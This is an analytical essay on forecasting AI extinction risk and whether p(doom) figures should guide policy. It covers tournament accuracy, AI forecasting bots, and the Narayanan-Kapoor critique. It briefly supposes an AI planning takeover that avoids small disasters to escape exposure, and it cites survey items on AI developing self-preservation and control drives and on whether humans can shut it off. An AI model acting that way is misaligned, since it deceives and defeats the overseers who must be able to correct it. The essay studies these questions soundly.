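A prediction market lets people trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, and for elections the price is a useful estimate of the probability. But nobody would be alive to collect on extinction, so a ticket that pays $1 if humanity dies out before 2050 is worth nothing to someone who plans to hold it, even if they are certain it will happen. A buyer could profit only by reselling the ticket at a higher price.

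The price can also be too high. Suppose it is 5 cents and a sceptic thinks it should be 0.1 cents. To bet against extinction, the sceptic has to pay 95 cents now for $1 in 2050. That is a gain of about 0.2% a year, far less than an ordinary savings account pays. Unless the market pays interest, the sceptic won't bet, and the price will stay at 5 cents.

In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky partly solved the problem of collecting on a bet about the end of the world by paying the person who expects it first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with goals at odds with ours has not ended the world by the start of 2030. This lets Yudkowsky spend the money before any catastrophe, while Caplan can still collect if there isn't one. If neither cared when the money arrived, the terms would suit Yudkowsky only if he put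 the chance of this catastrophe above 50%.

People do care when money arrives, however, and the bet amounts to a 13-year loan at 5.5% a year above inflation. Bank loans also go unpaid if the world ends, so someone who can borrow from a bank at 3% above inflation should do that instead, whatever their probability of doom. Small risks are even harder to detect. A 5% chance of doom over 13 years would justify only about 0.4 percentage points of extra interest a year, which is less than the usual difference between two people's borrowing rates. The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay in 2030. A bet like this shows that both people will stand by their views in public, but it does not measure their credences well.

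### The first 38 answers from the 2022 tournament

Researchers can also check whether forecasters who did well on questions that have already resolved see more or less danger than other forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* does this for the first 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

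Overall, the superforecasters and the experts (judged on questions in their own fields) were almost equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

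AI was the great exception to slow movement. On three tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, progress was much faster than either group expected:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
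| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

These four events weren't independent, because the same general advance in language models lay behind them all. If they had been, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If they were effectively one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. The experts were also wrong in the same direction, giving each result less than a 50% chance.

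In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they captured only 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. So the tournament gives no general reason to trust whoever expects the most change.

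The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate participants did not consistently give higher or lower risk estimates than the others.

That result should not count for much on either side, because 38 questions are too few to rank people who are nearly equal in skill. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* puts the number needed to separate consistent skill from luck at around 100. The accuracy scores also combined questions about AI with others about renewable energy and nuclear weapons, so someone who understood AI well could have lost points on a hydrogen question. Even a clear ranking would describe skill over a few years at most. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence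 now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is an impressive advantage, but forecasts about 2100 have to look more than 26,000 days ahead.

### Eighteen months of surprises

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares more recent forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025, so his own forecasts are among those he checks. Some of his comparisons are:

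| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
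| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would take six months usually took six to 18.

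The evidence is limited partly because Todd chose the measures, and the result suits the view he argued in March 2025, that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. He does fault his own forecasting, citing his estimate of a 7% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2027. The results in mathematics and programming also share causes, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes.

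Todd's finding that most forecasters expected less progress than happened can be right even if the boldest claims often missed their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one hit among the five predictions it has settled, the Olympiad gold medal. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the most famous predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and its yes-or-no verdicts count a prediction that comes true a few months late as a complete failure, whereas Todd measures how far off people were.

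Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports two explanations from researchers for why people who forecast elections so well did so badly on AI. The first is that they made a single mistake, underestimating AI between 2022 and 2026. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is sometimes wrong, and when many questions depend on the same cause, many forecasts can be wrong at once. The second is that superforecasters' usual method, starting from how often something has happened and adjusting a little, suits AI badly, and that extending the trend in computing power would have worked better.

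Extending that trend did not guarantee an accurate date either. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" predicted when AI would match humans by estimating how much computing power a human-like system might need and how quickly computing power would grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of the report's premises held up, but its central date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late.

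### Does underrating progress mean underrating danger?

People who were wrong about AI's abilities are not necessarily wrong about its dangers. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.38% probability of extinction caused by AI. By their own numbers, becoming certain that powerful AI would arrive by 2070 would raise that to above 1.5%. If the new figure is only slightly above 1.5%, it is about four times their original estimate but still around half the experts' 3%.

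The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions have even less to correct. Raising their probability that dangerous systems are feasible from 80% to 100%, and changing nothing else, would lift their overall estimate only from 1% to 1.25%. Their total was low mainly because they expected people to contain failures, and a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence of whether people will.

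Rapid progress could also raise the risk because it leaves less time to find and fix problems. Experts on the Longitudinal Panel estimated much higher risks under rapid progress than under slow progress. Anyone who agrees with them and had expected slow progress has good reason to raise their estimate.

The best argument for a wider inference is that forecasters who start from past frequencies will give AI-caused human extinction a low probability because it has never happened, and would have given an AI winning a gold medal a low probability for the same reason. The method's failure on the medal is a reason to doubt it on extinction. But many things that have never happened continue not to happen, and the same caution would have improved forecasts about hydrogen and carbon capture. The failures on AI show that a lack of precedent is weak evidence about what AI systems can do, but they don't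 show how people will respond.

Sceptics can point out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast, which he thinks was clearly correct, from the prediction that it would transform the world. He finds the lack of disruption more puzzling because progress was so fast. This is some evidence that society will absorb AI slowly. It is weaker evidence about a takeover or an engineered virus, because neither would require AI to spread through the economy first, and a single capable system in a company's data centre might be enough.

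So given this record, people who were calm mainly because they thought powerful AI was far off should raise their estimates. People who rely on society's ability to contain the danger have much less reason to change theirs. Forecasts of actual harm would provide better evidence about this second group.

### AI systems as forecasters

In the past year, AI systems have become some of the best forecasters. They are language models with added tools. They search for information, work out how often similar events have occurred and produce a probability. Some developers have several models research parts of a question and debate the answer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes one system that read election results in Amharic from documents on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board to answer a single question. Developers can test a system on past events by giving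 it only information from before those events, which is impossible with a person who remembers the result.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' scores per question, where zero would mean a draw and a negative number means that the people won:

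| Period | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time. But results vary so much between questions that a modest human advantage could go unnoticed. Individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together, though they held six of the top ten places in summer, down from nine in spring. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

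Other comparisons gave similar results. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times. Telling the Future compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. It gives more weight to the institute's July finding that the best AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on the institute's own benchmark.

None of this shows that AI systems can forecast AI catastrophe. They were no better than people at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Telling a system to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress doesn't help, because the system raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow from that progress. The institute also found about a year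 ago that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones, and most arguments about AI risk depend on conditions.

Conditional forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see how often each result follows. The game is far simpler than the real world, but the experiment can at least show whether a system can distinguish "what will happen if" from "what will this cause".

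### A ladder of harms

In Tetlock's Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI systems estimate the chances of increasingly severe AI disasters. The most severe is the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that the systems put the chance of AI causing such a loss at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a loss that large from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

The 2050 figure is compatible with the median expert forecast in the Longitudinal Panel, which ranged from 1% to 5% depending on the pace of progress. The match doesn't independently confirm the experts' forecast, because the systems may be repeating human experts, as the 241 language models in Kauk's study probably did.

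Results on a lower rung, such as a thousand deaths, can change the estimate for the top one. Any AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity also kills a thousand people, so

P(largest disaster) = P(at least a thousand deaths) × P(largest disaster if at least a thousand deaths)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a disaster that kills at least a thousand people and a 0.4% chance of the largest disaster, which implies a 4% chance of the second if the first happens. If smaller disasters then turn out to be twice as common as expected, the forecaster should raise the 10% to 20%, which doubles the estimate for the largest disaster to 0.8%. But those results don't test the 4%, which a worried person might put at 40%. Disasters of intermediate size, such as ones that kill a million people, would test part of that figure, but they are too rare to do so often.

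The second factor may also change as the first one becomes clearer. A few disasters with a thousand deaths each could frighten governments into strict controls, which would make the largest disaster less likely. An AI planning to take over would have reason to avoid smaller disasters that might expose it, so a decade without them would be less reassuring about takeover than about accidents. For misuse and accidents, large disasters are more likely to resemble small ones, so success at forecasting small disasters is a better guide to success at forecasting large ones. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks its human panel about smaller AI disasters, which will allow researchers to compare human and machine forecasts of harm long before 2050.

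## Should these probabilities guide policy?

Governments have to make decisions about AI long before forecasts of harm can have a track record. In September 2026, one estimate, 10%, dominated the public argument about what governments should do.

### How 10% became news

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), agreed and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". This was his own estimate, not Anthropic's. He also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He later said that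 the risk from current models is low, according to *‘AI could kill all humans’* (Financial Express).

The next day, the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton about the estimate. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes him as saying that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that it would be very foolish to assume the risk is as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly.

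Several articles misreported Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk by 2036. L'Express's *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* attributed it to Coxon. The Irish Times changed the deadline to 2030, probably by confusing it with Coxon's. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which warns readers not to mistake the number for science, also gave the deadline as 2030. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years implies only about a 4% risk by the end of 2030.

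The number came with requests to governments. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* mentions a letter in which more than 1,000 research staff at leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Hinton spoke at a briefing for US senators on 16 September. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, argued against both new regulation and slowing down. The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026) quotes his estimate for 2030, which was no more methodical than Hubinger's.

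Huang also objected that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist says it. Hinton replied in an interview with The Guardian, covered by DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, that he was not predicting anything. He said he only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. But this comparison works only if 10% is at least a rough estimate of the risk. Every car has some chance of rolling over, and people get in because they think the chance is tiny.

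### Three ways to justify a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" about as important as the Industrial Revolution. (Arvind is not Prakash Narayanan, the commentator who put his probability of doom at zero.) They had already argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't act on such figures. They describe three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is sound: past cases, a trusted theory, or the forecaster's judgement.

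Past cases are a good basis for estimating probabilities in car insurance, where choosing a different set of drivers might change an estimate by only 20%. They work less well in geopolitics, although Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro can be compared with other events, such as failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

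A good enough theory can replace past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory connects an AI system's abilities to the chance that people lose control of it.

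That leaves judgement, which a forecaster can support with a track record. But Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that good calibration on elections does not show that a forecaster can predict an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters' judgements differ too much to guide policy. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that any informed person could have produced.

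Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, the people who lose out deserve an explanation they can examine, and an expert's guess of a 10% chance of catastrophe does not give them one.

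This argument is convincing about what governments owe the public, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons the estimates might be inflated, such as the status that a high p(doom) can bring among people who work on AI safety. They leave out reasons for underestimation because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That is a rule about who must justify a policy, but anyone who wants the best estimate has to consider errors in both directions, including the superforecasters' failure to foresee how fast AI would progress.

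### Could anyone notice inflated estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters could exaggerate rare dangers without anyone finding out. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and on those events F's expected logarithmic score is better by about 0.0025 nats. Luck affects the scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that F is better, or a trillion under the Brier score.

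These enormous numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 110,000 questions give F a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score. If every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,100 are enough. So researchers can detect exaggeration when they have many rare events to study. For AI catastrophe, they have far fewer than 1,100 comparable questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the usual forecasting records cannot replace them, because those records consist mostly of more likely events.

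Another of their points is weaker. They say that forecasters who are unsure of a probability do best to report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so heavily. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean. Someone who thinks 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right should report 2.8%. That may look inflated because it is well above the median of 0.55%, but it is also the right probability to use for a bet.

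### What Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't object when academics or companies forecast AI catastrophe for their own purposes. In the preface to the 2026 reissue, they say they are not accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and considers it extremely valuable.

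Narayanan and Kapoor would like governments to use forecasts of nearer events, such as changes in employment or military spending on AI, as long as the forecast questions define those events meaningfully. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it was of little use to governments, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

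### When an accurate number is no help

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy* (2026), told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and that people's wishes influence them. Véliz takes the wide spread of estimates as a sign that forecasters are clueless, and worries that fear increases the danger because frightened people may freeze or hand power to whoever promises safety. Véliz gives no measurements of this effect, and fear can also lead governments to take sensible precautions. Véliz also argues that the people who decide how fast to develop AI are mostly not the people who carry the risk, a point that does not depend on any forecast.

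Harford asks what the forecasts are for. People often make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation. He retells a story from *Prophecy* about an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France planned to execute. Asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, which gave Louis a reason to keep him alive.

Harford's best example is a maker of mainframe computers whose planners made a sincere, careful forecast of world demand for computing power but never seriously asked what kind of machines would supply it. Their figure could have been exactly right without helping the company foresee laptops and game consoles. Similarly, even if a p(doom) of 10% were perfectly accurate, a government would not know from it whether to spend its money on securing biology laboratories or on testing AI systems for deception.

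Probabilities can also lose their meaning when forecasters pass them to policymakers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for estimates about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then treat as vague fears again.

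### Why critics of the numbers still need them

Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus and previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to state probabilities still rely on them. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and which range they mean. Véliz's view that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than more worried groups is also a rough estimate.

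Hickman argues that stated numbers are easier to criticise, and one of her examples accidentally shows this. She imagines someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million, sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the person's total. If the person had instead called catastrophe "extremely unlikely" and an attack "worrying", nobody could have spotted the mistake.

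Hickman also recalls the weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when one news outlet ran a headline saying that Russia would not invade and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". The Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January, then reached 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. This shows that numbers can help people follow an unusual danger. But Russia had invaded Ukraine before, and forecasters learned the answer within weeks, so we can learn little from this case about forecasts of extinction.

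Waiting for good evidence can also do harm. A contributor to the forum discussion *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* distinguishes cautious predictions from cautious decisions. In the early months of COVID-19, many experts said there was too little evidence that masks worked, but did not suggest wearing them anyway as a precaution. Someone who demands a validated model before acting on AI risk makes a similar choice, because such a model may not exist until after the catastrophe. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where it first appeared, argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either.

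### Belief and plausibility

Some analysts would keep the mathematics but stop asking for a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) starts with the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

If the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. But you know of only one star, so the evidence supports a star only to the degree 1/6. This is what Lohn calls the Belief in a star. (It is a technical term and differs from a credence.) Only two sides are definitely not stars, so a star remains possible to the degree 4/6, which is its Plausibility. For any claim:

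Belief = the weight of the evidence for it

Plausibility = 1 − the weight of the evidence against it

The difference between them is ignorance, which is 3/6 for the die. When there is no ignorance, Belief, Plausibility and probability are the same.

Lohn applies this to the concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 project, whose probabilities he takes to be 25% and 0.1%, close to the medians of 20% and 0.12% given earlier. He calculates a probability by ignoring the ignorance and dividing the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence. The same 25% can then stand for very different states of knowledge:

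| Case | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Concerned person with no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Concerned person who is almost wholly ignorant | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Sceptic who is half ignorant | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

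The people in the last two rows agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it. Discussing that disagreement would be more productive than exchanging estimates of 25% and 0.1%. Hinton's remarks to the BBC also make more sense in these terms. He said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk and that it would be foolish to assume it is 1%, which amounts to saying that ignorance is high and evidence against catastrophe is weak.

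Lohn doesn't know which rows describe the real participants, because nobody asked them. He therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Adding these two questions would take almost no extra effort.

The calculations are harder to defend. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they assign the remainder to there being no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses for conflicting evidence. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts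 have had less practice with them than with probabilities.

Converting the measures back into a probability requires just as much care. One common method leaves out the ignorance, which gives the half-ignorant sceptic a probability of 0.1%. Another splits the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which gives 25%. The entire gap between the two groups can come from the choice of how to treat ignorance.

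### From a range to a decision

A simpler alternative to a point estimate is a range, such as 0.1% to 10%, with no claim that any value in it is more likely than another. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. It differs from being equally confident in every value, which would lead someone to bet as if the probability were the midpoint. Belief and Plausibility are sometimes the lower and upper ends of such a range, though Lohn warns that they may not be when experts contradict each other.

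A range represents uncertainty honestly, but policymakers also need a rule for acting on it, and Lohn doesn't offer one. Suppose a government would require licences for the most powerful AI systems if the risk of catastrophe were at least 1%. For the half-ignorant sceptic, Belief is 0.05% and Plausibility is about 50%, so the government would require licences if it acted on Plausibility but not if it acted on Belief. If it used a weighted average of the two, it would require licences even if Plausibility got only 2% of the weight.

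Neither Belief nor Plausibility is a good guide to policy on its own. Governments that acted only on Belief would ignore every unprecedented danger until there was evidence of it. Acting only on Plausibility would require them to prepare even for an alien invasion, unless they had strong evidence against one.

A more cautious rule is to adopt a policy only if it is worthwhile at every probability in the range. If the range is 0.1% to 10%, emergency drills that are worthwhile at any risk above 0.05% pass this test. A long pause in AI development that makes sense only above 5% fails, but so does a promise never to pause, since that would be a mistake at 10%. The government then falls back on its default, and the argument becomes one about who has to justify a change, which can't be settled by describing the uncertainty more precisely. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those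 who want restrictions, while others think companies must show that their systems are safe.

### What a government can use

Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter at AI Snake Oil, raised a problem that affects both point estimates and ranges. A policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, and a forecast that allows for this would be lower. Treating that lower forecast as a reason not to prepare would be a mistake. Analysts avoid it by estimating the risk from asteroids without any human response. Sharpe sees no such baseline for AI, because AI exists only through human action and companies already try to make their products controllable to sell them. He concludes that probabilities are useless here.

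That goes too far, because a forecaster can compare two specific policies without a neutral baseline. Someone who expects a licensing law to cut the risk from 10% to 9.9% has less reason to support it than someone who expects a cut from 1% to 0.5%, even though the first person's estimate of the risk is ten times as high. But Sharpe's objection does rule out choosing policies based on a single overall p(doom), even an accurate one, and this applies to low figures as well as high ones. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suggests that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their low estimates already assume regulation and can't be used as a reason not to regulate.

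Because no method for estimating these probabilities has been tested, no government should treat 10% as a measurement or offer it as the only reason for restricting what people may do. Huang's 0% isn't a measurement either. Experts can still share their estimates, because a number given with reasons lets others see how much weight the expert puts on those reasons and whether they fit together.

A rough number is enough for some decisions. Another of Hanania's readers says that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for very similar policies. This is right for any policy that is worthwhile at 2%, but many superforecasters give estimates well below that, and an expensive policy could be worthwhile on most AI experts' estimates but not on theirs. The numbers are therefore more useful for deciding on cheap precautions than on drastic ones, where people most want to quote them.

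Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander would add that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Preparing for pandemics arguably meets both conditions, since an engineered virus is one way AI could contribute to a catastrophe. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations since 2009, but governments never carried out most of them, even though they had far better evidence for this danger than anyone has for AI takeover. Better evidence would therefore not be enough by itself to make governments act, though poor evidence may still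 be a good reason to distrust a p(doom).

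## How can informed critics be found, and what do they argue?

Anyone who wants to test an estimate of AI risk needs critics who know the reasoning behind it. Such critics are scarce because people who find the case for concern weak seldom spend months studying it, so most of the people who know it best already believe it.

Suppose 1,000 researchers hear the case in outline and 100 find it plausible. Half of those 100 go on to study it closely, but only 18 of the other 900 (2%) do. Even if studying the case changes nobody's mind, 50 of the 68 well-informed researchers (74%) will find it plausible. Someone who polled only those 68 could easily conclude that studying the case makes people believe it.

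Many critics argue against a version of the case for AI catastrophe that hardly anyone holds. Often it is the version in which machines become conscious and turn on their makers, as in films. The usual case requires only a system that pursues a goal and would get further with more power, whether or not it is conscious.

### How well AI experts know the case

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors of machine-learning papers, to test how familiar AI experts are with the basic ideas. Of the 111 who responded, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

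Most respondents (63%) had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Carlsmith's argument relies on this idea, which is that survival and power help with almost any goal. Another 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Respondents who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

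Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the subject implausible may not read about it. Most of the safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship, so they were likely to be both worried and well read.

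Two other results count against Field's explanation. First, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article, and found no clear change in anyone's views. Second, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most did not know the term for that idea. A vocabulary test can therefore miss people who have understood the argument.

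The survey is more useful for showing where the two groups disagree. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.7 and academics 3.4 for the claim that such drives will emerge. For the claim that people can always turn the systems off, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. Only about ten safety researchers took part, but the results suggest that the groups disagree more about whether people can stop AI than about what it will try to do.

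### Signs of a serious critic

A quick way to check whether a critic understands the case for concern is to ask them to summarise it, then ask its supporters whether they accept the summary. The economist Bryan Caplan, who made the bet with Yudkowsky about the end of the world, proposed a stricter version called the ideological Turing test. A sceptic writes a page defending the case, an organiser mixes it with pages by believers, and other believers guess which page the sceptic wrote. If they do no better than chance, the sceptic understands the view.

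Worried people can fail this test too. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society will absorb AI slowly and can keep it under control. The main reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, comes from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at forecasting elections and similar events. The reply objected that evolution had no reason to make human brains perfect forecasters. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that this missed the point, because they count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability.

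A critic also needs expertise on the premise they dispute. In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were fairly optimistic about AI safety. Bergal (2020) noticed in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that many of their reasons weren't technical. One was that AI researchers will stop and repair a faulty system instead of patching it and releasing it again. Economists or sociologists may judge that better than computer scientists.

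Serious critics can say what would change their minds. Rohin Shah, one of the five, named historical studies of how people have handled new technologies as evidence that could change his. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said a fairly general personal assistant that worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment.

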